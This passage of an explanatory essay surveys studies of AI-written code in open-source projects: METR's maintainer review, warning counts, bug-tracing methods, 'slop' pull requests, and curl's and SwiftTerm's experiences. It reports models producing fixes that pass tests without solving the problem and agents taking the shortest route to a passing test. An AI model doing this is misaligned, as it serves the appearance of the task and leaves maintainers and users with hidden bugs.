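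The maintainers could reject a fix because it didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or was poorly written, for example if it was long-winded or didn't follow the project's conventions. Their reasons varied by model. They accepted far more fixes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. With Claude Opus 4, the share they accepted hardly rose, but many fixes that would previously have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models.

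These rejections aren't equally serious for a maintainer. A clumsy fix that works may need only another round of comments, but reviewers can miss one that passes the tests without fixing the bug, leaving users to discover the problem.

GPT-5 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with maintainers on code quality but better with Veracode's security scanner. In October 2025, GPT-5 passed 70% of Veracode's tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 50%. Even one model has no single defect rate to put into the formula, because the rate depends on what a project counts as a defect.

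Other details of METR's study could have biased its results in either direction. METR deleted stray debugging files from the AI fixes and asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which CPython's core team treats as grounds for rejection. But the maintainers couldn't run their projects' automated checks, and knew only that the fixes had passed a set of tests. The review also may not have been fully blind, because maintainers could have recognised fixes that their own projects had merged, or guessed from the style that an AI wrote a fix.

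The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest fixes, so a strict reviewer could explain the difference as easily as the project could. The human fixes for the benchmark problems averaged only about 17 changed lines, so the study is a poor guide to pull requests the size of Collina's.

The study also doesn't settle whether maintainers' verdicts are catching up with test scores. The verdicts improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than the scores, but this estimate is uncertain. The difference falls to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR counts only models that were the best available when they came out. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and METR warns that later ones might give different results.

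### Warnings in human and AI code

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo published a much larger comparison, *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, in September 2026. They collected 787,562 functions that people had written for open-source projects in Python, Java and C, and asked three models to complete each function from its description and opening line. They then checked all the versions with static analysis, software that examines code without running it and warns about suspicious patterns.

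The table gives the share of functions with at least one warning. The OpenAI model is GPT-3.5 Turbo for Python and Java, and gpt-oss-20B for C.

| | Human | OpenAI | DeepSeek-Coder | Qwen2.5-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General warnings, Python | 55% | 39% | 61% | 62% |
| General warnings, Java | 34% | 35% | 70% | 27% |
| General warnings, C | 46% | 42% | 49% | 46% |
| Security warnings, Python | 5.6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 5.7% |
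| Security warnings, Java | 3.0% | 8.2% | 19.6% | 6.1% |
| Security warnings, C | 8.9% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 6.7% |

The ranking for general warnings varies by language. Qwen2.5-Coder did worst of the four in Python and best in Java. The models did worse than people in six of the nine comparisons, but in two of those six the difference was about a point or less.

The security results are less favourable to AI, since the models did worse in eight of the nine comparisons. But in C, the human code had the highest number of serious warnings, 13,565 compared with 5,941 to 11,491 for the models. Most of those 13,565 warnings were for buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory it has set aside. Differences between models and languages are often larger than the difference between AI and people, and a maintainer who applied one rule to all AI-written code would be ignoring them.

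A warning also doesn't always indicate a bug. Nearly half of the warnings about human Python code, 202,259 out of 429,247, came from one rule against using parts of a component that its author has marked as internal. Programmers often break this rule on purpose. In C, one of the most common warnings appears when two neighbouring inputs to a function have the same type, because a caller could mix them up, but functions in C's own standard library are also written that way.

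Analysers can even warn about a fault that can't happen. In a task that Pearce and colleagues set in 2021, Copilot wrote code that converted three random numbers to text and left room for 32 characters each. Numbers of that type can be up to 47 characters long, so the analyser flagged the program as vulnerable. But these numbers came from C's standard random-number function, whose largest result on ordinary computers has ten digits. With the decimal point and six decimal places, the text is at most 17 characters long and always fits.

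Defects that the analyser misses are probably a more important source of error. A function that returns the wrong answer may trigger no warning, and Improta and colleagues didn't test whether any of the functions worked. A model could therefore score well by doing less. The AI-written functions were about half as long as the human ones, and the researchers suspect that the models left out error handling and unusual cases. DeepSeek-Coder returned nothing for 19,612 of the Python tasks, which left the analyser nothing to warn about. Qwen2.5-Coder had a low rate of security warnings in C at least partly because 16% of its C output was empty or too garbled to analyse.

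Improta and colleagues argue that false alarms should largely cancel out, since the same tool checks every author's code in a given language. That holds only if people and models trigger false alarms equally often. They clearly don't for the rule about internal parts, which produced 202,000 warnings for the human Python code and about 7,000 for GPT-3.5's. The researchers note this exception.

The three models in the main comparison are also old, so Improta and colleagues gave 600 of the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026. Unlike the older models, it wrote functions nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java. Its code triggered general warnings on 65% of the tasks, compared with 64% for the human code, so the gap on this measure almost disappeared.

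Claude Opus 4.8's code still triggered security warnings on more tasks than the human code did, 30% compared with 23%. The difference was clearest in Python, where the figures were 28% and 15.5%, and where serious warnings appeared on 7.5% of the AI functions and 1.5% of the human ones. Code that could let an attacker pass commands to the operating system drew 26 warnings in the AI-written Python and 8 in the human-written Python. The difference in Java was small enough to be chance, and in C it was borderline.

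The researchers drew these 600 tasks from a set on which at least two of the older models had each triggered three or more warnings, with at least one kind of fault in common. They didn't filter the human code this way. If Claude Opus 4.8 shares some habits with the older models, the test exaggerates how poorly its code compares with human code. In that case, the near-tie on general warnings is more impressive, and the security gap could be smaller on ordinary work.

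### From models to submissions

Before a maintainer sees AI-written code, a contributor has chosen the task and the model, and may also have asked for safe code, run the tests, discarded bad drafts and rewritten the one they submit. Controlled tests remove these steps, which makes them useful for comparing models but means that none of them measures qA.

A contributor's checking can greatly change how often AI-written code is flawed. Suppose a model's functions are flawed 44% of the time without review. A contributor who fixes three-quarters of the flawed functions will submit flawed ones 11% of the time, while one who checks nothing will submit them 44% of the time. The second contributor's functions are four times as likely to be flawed, even though the same model, with the same test score, wrote both sets of code.

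The human samples in these comparisons have a similar problem, which tends to make people look good. METR used only human fixes that projects had already merged. Improta and colleagues took their human functions from published open-source code, much of it from popular projects. Neither sample includes the broken or half-finished changes that people also send to maintainers, so qH in a real queue is probably higher than these baselines suggest. The gap between AI-written and human-written submissions could therefore be smaller than in the tests, or larger if people who use AI check their work less.

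The controlled tests are more useful for deciding where to look in a review. If a model wrote a Python change that passes a user's text to the operating system, the results for Claude Opus 4.8 are a good reason to read that part first. METR's maintainers also rejected enough fixes that had passed automated tests to show that a pass is a poor reason to merge an agent's first draft unread.

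## What happens to AI-written code after it is merged

Version control records every later edit to merged code, so researchers can see whether developers reverted a change, fixed it or left it alone. Unlike a controlled test, this history reflects the work of contributors and reviewers as well as the model's. In most of the recent comparisons, merged AI-written code causes bugs about as often as human-written code, or slightly less often. The results on later maintenance are more mixed.

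### Tracing a bug to the change that caused it

The usual method for finding the commit that introduced a bug is SZZ, named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It starts from the commit that fixed the bug. Suppose an online shop should deliver free on orders of £50 or more, but it charges for an order of exactly £50. A programmer changes "more than 50" to "at least 50" and commits the edit with the message "fix delivery charge". The researcher's software finds the word "fix", identifies the line the programmer replaced, and looks up the previous commit that changed that line. SZZ counts that earlier commit as the bug-inducing change.

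This can go wrong in several ways. If someone only re-indented the line in April, the basic method picks the April commit. If the fix adds a forgotten check without replacing anything, there is no old line to look up. If the shop didn't lower its threshold to £50 until May, the March commit was correct when its author wrote it.

Researchers can test SZZ's accuracy where developers have recorded which commit caused a bug. Linux developers have done this since October 2013 with a "Fixes:" tag that names the faulty commit (*LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits*, 2026). *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) used a common version of SZZ. In an earlier evaluation, that version found 67% of the known bug-inducing commits, but only 39% of the commits it picked were correct. Newer versions let a language model direct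 the search, and *AgentSZZ* (2026) reports a combined accuracy score 15% to 27% above the previous best method. The comparisons of AI and human code below use older or cruder techniques.

Errors on this scale tend to hide differences between AI and human code. If 15% of changes introduced a bug, a tool with those two scores would flag about 26% of all changes. If the tool makes mistakes equally often in both groups, the gap between them would appear at roughly half its true size.

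Reverts are easy to count, but *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) warns that a redesign or clean-up can also lead to a revert. Counting reverts misses bugs that someone fixes with a new edit. Counting follow-up fixes catches more of those bugs, but busy parts of a project get more edits of every kind, including fixes.

### Reverts and fixes across open-source projects

Khosravani and Mockus used their census of open-source commits to compare three agents, Claude Code and the open-source coding tools OpenHands and Aider, with the people working on the same projects.

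| Agent | Agent's commits later reverted | Human commits later reverted | Human bug fixes that directly follow an agent's commit, relative to the agent's share of commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1.1% | 1.6% | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.38% | 1.03% | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.17% | 0.90% | 0.56 |

Developers reverted Claude Code's commits less often than human ones, by about five in every thousand, but they reverted OpenHands commits more often than human ones, by three or four in every thousand. Khosravani and Mockus suggest that people use OpenHands more in brand-new projects, where they try things out and discard them. Knowing only that AI wrote a commit is therefore not enough to predict whether developers are more or less likely to revert it than a human one.

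The last column comes from a simplified form of SZZ. For each human commit that looked like a bug fix, Khosravani and Mockus found the previous commit to the same file and checked whether an agent had made it. If Claude Code made 30% of a project's commits and authorship had nothing to do with bugs, about 30% of the human fixes should directly follow a Claude Code commit. A ratio of 0.33 means only about 10% did. All three ratios are well below 1, which would suggest that agents introduced fewer bugs than their share of commits predicts, if the previous commit were a reliable guide to where a bug came from.

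In a check of 357 pairs, each made up of a human fix and a file it changed, the shortcut and ordinary line-by-line SZZ agreed 99% of the time on whether an AI or a person had made the earlier change. The shortcut picked an AI slightly more often (2.0% against 1.1%), so the true ratios might be even lower, but the difference is only about seven pairs against four. Always answering "human" would also have matched line-by-line SZZ in almost 99% of cases, so the check is little evidence of how the shortcut handles AI commits.

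There are other reasons to treat these ratios with caution. Between 15% and 46% of the later commits are missing from the data, so the commit that seems to come just before a fix often isn't the one that did. Khosravani and Mockus call the ratios their weakest evidence. The baseline is also doubtful, because people tend to return to files they have been working on. If one developer edits the payment code by hand while a colleague uses an agent on the website, most human commits will follow other human commits, whether they fix a bug or add a feature. The count also leaves out bugs that an agent both introduced and repaired.

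One result in the census, however, could mean that AI-written code added bugs. After projects adopted Claude Code, bug fixes made up a larger share of commits in 18 of 20 projects, with a median rise of 9.9 percentage points. Khosravani and Mockus think this is because developers give the agent repair work, since 55.4% of its commit messages contain bug-fix words, compared with 41.8% of human ones in the same projects. Their explanation is plausible, but it rests partly on the low ratios, so the data doesn't rule out that some of the extra fixes repaired new AI-written bugs.

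### Comparing changes from the same project

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared agent and human code more directly, using pull requests from popular Python projects. They identified the pull requests made by five agents (OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Claude Code, Cursor and Devin). They then divided the time between each project's first and last agent pull request into four equal periods and sampled equal numbers of merged agent and human pull requests from each period, 2,275 of each kind in total.

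In every quarter, a smaller share of the agent changes contained a bug-inducing commit. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter (p = 0.021), meaning that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 2% of the time. In the other three, p ranged from 0.11 to 0.56. With four such tests, there is about an 8% chance of getting at least one result that strong by luck, so this is weak evidence that agent changes are safer.

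The effect size in the last quarter was 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues call this negligible, but if a fifth of the changes introduced bugs, it would mean a gap of about five percentage points, which many maintainers would care about. The study found no sign that merged agent changes cause more bugs, but it can't establish that they cause fewer.

The study also compares different kinds of work. The agents most often worked on documentation, dependencies (the outside components a program relies on) and testing, and correcting documentation can't crash a program. The human changes came from the same projects and periods, but the researchers didn't match them by task.

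*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) allows for some of the differences between developers. It studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026, output per developer had roughly doubled, and the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

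He and colleagues checked how often a developer opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days of merging a change. They compared each developer's AI-labelled changes with the same developer's other changes from the same month, adjusting for size. A bug fix followed the AI-labelled changes 5.3 percentage points more often, and a new feature followed them 4.8 points more often. Developers who were using AI heavily were doing more work of all kinds. Fixes rose by an estimated 0.3 points more than features did, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78). Over 14 days the difference was 0.6 points (p = 0.63).

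This test counts only fixes by the original author and doesn't check whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change. It misses bugs that a colleague repaired or that a customer found a month later. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew about 2.6 times with AI use, while feature pull requests grew 2.1 times. Without the company's bug reports, He and colleagues couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old bugs or new ones.

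### Maintenance over the following months

A two-week window may be too short to show a difference. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, followed code for 90 days. They searched GitHub for comments such as "generated by ChatGPT" and matched each comment to the function or file it described. After seven days, AI-written and human-written code differed little. After 30 and 90 days, developers had edited the AI-written code more often, more people had worked on it, and it was slightly more likely to have needed a fix. A minority of the AI-written code needed repeated attention, but most needed little.

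The human-written comparison code comes from the same projects, from before AI first appears in them, so it should contain very little hidden AI use. But it comes only from stable periods, when the project wasn't growing or shrinking much. Code written in a quiet period is likely to need fewer later edits, whoever wrote it, so some of the difference could be due to timing.

Other studies disagree about maintenance, partly because they measure it differently. According to *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), some researchers wait three days and others at least five months, and some count any later commit to the file while others count only verified fixes. In one study that paper covers, developers removed agents' code at about the same rate as human code but corrected it at 1.49 times the human rate. In another, later edits mostly added features to AI-generated files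 but mostly fixed bugs in human ones. A third study, described in *Will It Survive?* (2026), found that a fix followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, a higher share than for human ones.

Code that works correctly can also take more work to merge or use more computing power. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) reports that developers reverted AI-generated changes about 0.9 times as often as human ones over a year. But the AI-generated changes failed to build more often at first, and reviewers raised 1.92 times as many objections that the author had to settle before merging. In production, the functions with the most AI-written code also used increasing amounts of computing power relative to mostly human-written ones. Developers seldom revert a slow function that gives the right answer, so a count of reverts would miss this increase.

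Technical debt is code that works now but makes later changes harder. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracked such problems in about 302,600 AI-written commits across 6,299 repositories and found that 22.7% of the problems remained in the latest version. That figure covers only AI commits, so it doesn't show whether people leave more or less debt behind. He et al. cite a controlled experiment in which developers had no more trouble extending code written with AI help than other code. But they also cite a study of open-source projects in which adopting Cursor briefly sped up development and left the code more complex over the long term.

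The results on duplication seem to conflict. People often complain that AI tools write new code when the project already has a function that does the job. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites a study of one Python project in which agents often did this. But Mao and colleagues found duplicated lines in 14% of AI-written code and 28% of human-written code, and nearly all of the gap came from text that matched code in other files.

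Software that searches for matching text can't detect that two functions do the same job if their code is worded differently. An AI agent that hasn't found a project's function for formatting dates may write its own, leaving the project with two functions to maintain and no matching lines. The code that people often copy and paste is easier to detect, but copying isn't obviously better.

### Security warnings and real incidents

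Mao and colleagues also ran the security scanner CodeQL on both groups. It raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI-written code and 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. Much of the difference comes from harmless leftovers, such as values that a program stores and never uses. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 per thousand lines for AI-written code and 0.52 for human code.

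Despite that near-tie overall, AI-written code had more high-risk alerts in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python. Improta and colleagues found the opposite for Python in a controlled test, where Claude Opus 4.8's code drew about twice as many security warnings as human code. The two studies used different models and scanners, and developers had already chosen and edited the code that Mao and colleagues collected. Reviewers won't get a consistent answer from these two studies about which languages need extra care with AI-written code.

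There is less evidence from actual failures. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026) draws on 914 commits that fix problems tied to AI-generated code, and it cites a Financial Times report that material from Amazon linked outages partly to AI-assisted changes. These cases show that AI-written code can cause problems, as human code can. To compare the two, you would also need to know how many outages human changes caused and how much code people and AI each wrote.

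*Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches published security advisories for signs of coding agents in the commits that repaired the flaws, which doesn't show who wrote the faulty code. Serious flaws can also stay hidden for years, and most AI-written code is very new. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues stopped collecting data in November 2025, and almost two-thirds of the agent pull requests they gathered came from Codex, which had only come out that May.

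### From merged code to unreviewed code

A model's draft passes through several filters before it can appear in any of these comparisons. *Between the Commits* (2026) examined the sessions in which Claude wrote an entire codebase. In 15 of 105 rounds of writing code, Claude introduced an error and corrected it before saving a commit. Eight of the errors were in tests, four were in the program itself, and three were failures to update a test. None of these errors appears in the project's history, and nobody has a comparable figure for human programmers.

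Developers also choose what work to give an agent and when. Mao and colleagues found that commits with AI-written code were less likely than human-written commits to fall in the month before a release (62% versus 69%), when a mistake would be most awkward. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), projects merge agents' changes to documentation and build settings most easily, and the changes they reject tend to be larger. Merged agent code may therefore come disproportionately from easy tasks.

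Undeclared AI use in the human group also makes the two groups look more alike than they are. It can make AI code look better than human code when it is worse only if the undeclared AI code is worse than the declared AI code, which is possible if careful people are more likely to declare their AI use.

Review is the filter that matters most to a maintainer. If reviewers treated AI-written and human-written code alike and caught the same fraction of defects in each, equal defect rates after review would imply equal rates before it. But reviewers may well be tougher on AI-written code. In the Python projects, maintainers merged about 77% of agents' pull requests and 85% of human ones, and in the C++ study, reviewers raised nearly twice as many objections to AI-generated changes.

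As a hypothetical example, suppose that reviewers accept every good change and that 10% of merged changes are defective, whether AI or a person wrote them. If reviewers miss 20% of the defective human changes but only 10% of the defective AI ones, then 36% of human submissions and 53% of AI submissions were defective. Merged AI code can therefore be as good as merged human code even when AI submissions are worse. This would fit METR's blinded study, in which maintainers accepted a smaller share of AI fixes than human ones even though both had passed the tests.

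Review is a weaker filter than this example assumes. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 717 agent pull requests by hand. According to Mazloomzadeh and colleagues' summary, the agent had failed at its task in only 35.7% of the rejected ones, so a lower merge rate doesn't directly measure worse code. Projects also merge some changes without review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the unreviewed share of agents' merged pull requests fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for humans. Some of the agent code in the earlier data therefore did reasonably well without review by a second person, although the person who submitted it may have checked it closely.

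These results are a fairly good reason for someone who inherits a codebase to look beyond the AI-written parts for ordinary bugs, but a much weaker reason for a maintainer to merge a new AI-written submission without reading it.

The closest evidence on what happens when people review less comes from the company that He and colleagues studied. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%, but reverts did not become more common. However, automated reviewers were checking about 84% of pull requests by the end, and the people submitting them were employees who would have to deal with their own mistakes. An open-source maintainer who receives a pull request from a stranger may have neither safeguard.

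## When submitting code stopped costing effort

The work of writing a pull request used to give maintainers some protection against bad changes from strangers. To send CPython a plausible fix for the log-file bug, a person had to find the right component, work out why it stopped trying, and write code that a reviewer wouldn't dismiss at a glance. Most people who couldn't do that never sent anything, so maintainers had some evidence of a contributor's ability before reading the change.

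Language models removed most of the work of preparing a code submission, but much less of the work of reviewing one. This gives a second reason for the authorship rule, apart from how well models write code. Even if a model's average draft were as good as a person's, a maintainer could reasonably worry that nobody had thought about a particular submission before sending it.

### Effort as a signal

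Writing a patch by hand was what economists call a costly signal, an action that reveals something about the people who take it because others would find it too burdensome or too rarely rewarding.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merged change is worth five hours of work to a contributor, either for the fix itself or for a line on a CV. Someone who knows the project needs three hours to write the change and has an 80% chance of getting it merged. The expected benefit is worth four hours of work, so they write it. Someone who doesn't know the project would need 20 hours to produce anything plausible and wouldn't bother even if a merge were certain, so the maintainer sees only the first person's work.

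If both people now have a model that writes a plausible fix in ten minutes, even the second person has reason to submit. That person may have only a 10% chance of a merge, but a merge is worth five hours of effort to them, so the chance is worth 30 minutes, three times as long as the attempt takes. Submitting is worthwhile for them at any chance above one in thirty. If a review takes an hour, the maintainer spends ten hours reviewing submissions with a 10% chance for each one worth merging, and the senders bear almost none of that burden.

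The drop in effort also lets in contributors whom maintainers would welcome. A user who ran into a real bug but didn't know the project's programming language used to file a complaint and wait. With a model, that user can send a patch. The effort once required kept out some useful contributions along with the careless ones, and maintainers can't predict from theory alone which kind will grow faster without it.

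### The pull requests that maintainers call slop

For *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with words such as "slop" or "AI spam" in the title or a label. Maintainers often rename or label a pull request this way once they decide it is slop. Discarding 173 false matches left 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects.

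The earliest is from July 2024. The monthly count stayed very low until the second half of 2025, then jumped from 13 in September to 50 in October. It was 62 in January 2026 and peaked at 342 in May. The counts for June and July, the last two months in the data, were nearly as high.

More than 99% of the projects had none, and half of the 76 affected projects had fewer than five. Transformers, a machine-learning library from the company Hugging Face, had 454, and Click, a Python library for building command-line programs, had 291. Together they accounted for 42% of the total. The true total is certainly higher, because many maintainers use other words or close such changes without labelling them. But some of the growth may only reflect the word "slop" becoming fashionable over the same months.

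The typical pull request in the collection is small, with one commit, two changed files and 37 changed lines. A study from before AI coding tools found the same medians for commits and files in ordinary pull requests. Maintainers gave the size of a change as their reason only 37 times.

Projects merged 11 of the 1,786 submissions and closed 97.9% without merging them, half of those within about six hours. The table lists every reason that maintainers gave more than 40 times, along with "no reason".

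| Reason for flagging or closing | Maintainers | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 439 | – |
| Broke the project's AI policy | 141 | – |
| Changes made no sense to the maintainer | 122 | – |
| "Looks AI to me", with nothing further | 117 | 54 |
| Pointless change | 92 | – |
| Broke other contribution guidelines | 88 | 79 |
| Author's profile, such as a new account sending many changes | 82 | 12 |
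| Duplicate of another open pull request | 76 | – |
| Too little evidence of testing | 67 | 10 |
| Didn't fix the underlying problem | 64 | – |
| Changes inconsistent with each other or the description | 49 | – |
| Fixed a fault that never occurs, or added an undiscussed feature | 46 | – |
| Failed to build | 42 | – |

Raskin and colleagues write that most of the pull requests got no explanation, but they count only 439 such cases, about a quarter of the 1,779 pull requests they could still examine. The real figure may be higher, because their full list of reasons has only 1,760 entries even though one pull request can appear under several reasons, so some cases must be missing. Transformers and Click account for 339 of the 439. Maintainers there may have been tired of explaining, had a policy of not arguing, or talked it over in private.

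Maintainers cited broken builds and wrong fixes 106 times. They complained more than twice as often, 232 times, that a change was pointless, duplicated another one, repaired something already fixed, or addressed a fault that never occurs. Contributors could have avoided many of these problems by spending an hour reading the project's open issues and pull requests, which fits the idea that they lacked effort more than coding skill. However, the stated reasons may not always be the real ones. A maintainer who simply disliked the look of a change may have cited the guidelines.

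The gap between the 0.6% merge rate and the older study's rate of about 85% doesn't show that AI-written changes are far worse than human ones. The researchers found the pull requests behind the 0.6% figure by searching for the label that maintainers put on changes they consider worthless, so almost none of them could have been merged. AI-written changes that maintainers liked didn't get the label, so the sample left them out.

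The collection may also include clumsy work by human beginners. Only 4.1% of submitters protested, and some of them said they had used no AI. The low rate is mild evidence that maintainers usually guessed right, but discouraged beginners may leave without protesting. We therefore can't use the study to estimate qA, the defective share of AI-written submissions. It is much better evidence of what annoys maintainers and how quickly they act on it.

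### Security reports to curl

Curl is a program and code library that transfers data over the internet and runs on billions of devices. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has written about AI submissions for years on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Most of these submissions are reports of security flaws rather than pull requests. The curl team decides whether each one describes a real vulnerability, and Stenberg publishes the share of all reports that do.

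From 2019 curl paid people for vulnerability reports through HackerOne, a website that handles them, which led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In May 2025 Stenberg announced that reporters would have to say whether they had used AI, and that curl would instantly ban anyone who sent slop. In the announcement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, he added that the team had never seen a valid report made with AI help. The authorship rule worked about as well for curl at that time as such a rule can.

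curl kept receiving more reports, with 86 in all of 2024 and 140 by late November 2025, according to Daniel (2025), in *[Daniel's week] November 28, 2025*, Stenberg's weekly email. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg wrote that the share of reports confirmed as real vulnerabilities had been above 15% in earlier years and fell below 5% in 2025. On those figures, the team read 54 more reports in 2025 than in 2024 but found at most seven real vulnerabilities, down from about 13.

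curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, to remove the incentive to invent them. Stenberg rejected a popular alternative, which was to charge reporters a small fee. A fee would have restored the cost of submitting directly, but international payments and refunds would have made work for the team, and some people with real findings would have stayed away. It also isn't clear how much the money mattered. HackerOne's figures showed no comparable rise at other open-source projects that paid rewards, such as Ruby and Rails, and Stenberg left open why curl had suffered more.

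Poor pull requests, by contrast, hadn't been a problem for curl. About 200 automated jobs check each one, and nobody needs to look at it until they pass. No such jobs check a long written argument that a security hole exists, so a person has to read it and work out why it is wrong.

In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg reported that by April 2026 slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI. The confirmed share was back at 15–16%, and reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In the time curl took to receive 100 reports and fewer than five real vulnerabilities in 2025, it would now receive 200 reports and about 30 real vulnerabilities. If curl had kept rejecting AI-assisted reports, it would have lost nearly all of them. Once everyone uses AI, knowing that a report is AI-written can't help anyone tell good reports from bad ones.

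curl had stopped paying only weeks earlier, so some of the improvement may have come from people who no longer had a reason to try their luck. Better tools are probably the larger cause. People from more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg that they saw the same trend, and curl's decision can't explain a change in theirs. This was an informal poll on social media, though, where people with nothing to report had less reason to answer.

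Better reports made the overload worse. The team can ban someone who sends nonsense, but when a flaw is real, it has to fix it, work out when the mistake entered the code, and write a public notice. By May more than one report was arriving each day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and Stenberg was working longer hours than ever. curl then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July, which *What the bliss taught us* (2026) calls "possibly our best project decision in a long while". Since late October the project has asked people to report minor flaws in public so that outsiders can help.

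In November, a single email from a scanning service run by Anthropic listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities in curl. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg reports that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its proposed fix would have created the vulnerability it described. So 41 of the 45 were real problems, a better rate than most human contributors achieve, but many were problems no user had ever run into. The team still spent days assessing the reports, and 11 of the bugs remained unfixed when Stenberg wrote. In September, the same service had found a flaw that Stenberg ranked among curl's worst in a long time.

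A fall in qA makes each submission more worth reading, but if submissions take almost no effort to produce, the queue can still grow faster than maintainers can read it. Stenberg doesn't see this as a reason to reject AI-assisted reports. He argues in *ignore the slop* that ignoring real flaws because an AI found them would leave curl's users exposed.

### Patches to SwiftTerm

Miguel de Icaza describes a similar change in pull requests in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026). SwiftTerm is a seven-year-old code library for building terminals, the windows in which people type text commands. De Icaza estimates that AI plays some part in about 80% of the pull requests the project now receives.

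De Icaza first saw AI-written patches while browsing forks, users' modified copies of the code. The patches tended to hide a symptom without fixing its cause. In one fork, somebody seemed to have had an agent try to fix every open issue in SwiftTerm, and none of the results was worth merging. Over the past year, by de Icaza's account, AI patches went from plainly wrong to "the right ballpark". The patches often still need work, because agents tend to take the shortest route to a passing test without considering the rest of the library.

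This is one maintainer's impression, with no count behind it. The early patches were also mostly experiments that their owners never submitted, while the later ones came from people who thought their fixes were good enough to send. Some of the improvement could come from that difference. Still, the timing matches Stenberg's, and de Icaza could compare earlier and later patches in the same codebase.

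De Icaza welcomes even imperfect patches, because each one shows that a user hit a real problem and cared enough to send a repair. A patch that took little effort can still show that a user needed the fix, but not when someone has simply asked an agent to find something to fix in a project. The complaints about pointless changes in Raskin and colleagues' data, and about faults that no user ever met in Stenberg's, both fit submissions that began with the code instead of with a user's problem. A maintainer could learn a good deal by asking contributors how they found the bug.

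Before language models, a sensible reply to a reviewer's hard question was decent evidence that the contributor understood the code. That evidence is now weaker too, because a contributor can paste the reviewer's objections into a chatbot and paste back whatever comes out. De Icaza calls someone who does this a "Promptsplainer".

To make reviewing easier, de Icaza runs a patch through the review tools in Claude and ChatGPT before reading it line by line. The tools often find design flaws and side effects that would take hours to trace by hand. If the contributor has vanished, de Icaza may repair the patch and merge it anyway. This narrows the gap between the effort of submitting code and the effort of reviewing it, but de Icaza pays for the tools and concedes that large projects with a few overstretched maintainers would find it hard to work this way.

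### How reviewers ration their attention

The extra work usually falls to reviewers. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) report on 239 practitioners in 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests. Since such pull requests became common, 78% had seen more work needing review, and 58% called the increase moderate or significant. When asked about low-effort AI submissions from newcomers, 26% called them a major problem and another 35% a minor one.

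Few respondents reject AI-written changes outright, but most set conditions before they review them. About two-thirds want the automated tests to pass first, 57% want a clear description, and 42% look for evidence that a known person will maintain the code. Only 19% apply the same criteria whoever wrote the change. The most common reason to postpone a review was a vague or generic AI-written description, chosen by 65%. Very large changes and missing tests followed, at 51% each.

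The difference remains even when code passes its tests. The survey asked people how willing they were to accept a change without asking for more explanation if it had passed its tests. For a refactor, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 52% were willing if a person had written it and 20% if an AI had. The survey probably overstates this gap, because the question about AI always came second and asked specifically about further explanation from a human, which may have nudged people towards wanting some. The answers are also self-reported, and the researchers recruited respondents partly because they had reviewed code in projects with many agent contributions.

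Most of these hurdles require the contributor to supply something that used to come with the code, such as a reason for the change or a person who will answer for it. Some of these things are easy to fake. A model can write a clear description in seconds, and a contributor can promise to maintain code and then disappear. Others are useful even when they take no effort to produce. In *Do excellent vulnerability reports*, Stenberg advises including a reproducer, a small program that makes the flaw appear. Models now write these easily, so a reproducer no longer shows that the reporter worked hard, but the team can run it to check whether the problem is real, which is more useful than a sign of effort.

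Stenberg also asks for an opening paragraph in the reporter's own words. Someone who understands the flaw can write it in a minute or two, but anyone else has to learn about the flaw first. That difference in effort makes the paragraph a useful signal of understanding, as long as the reporter doesn't have a model write it too.

### Rules aimed at the sender

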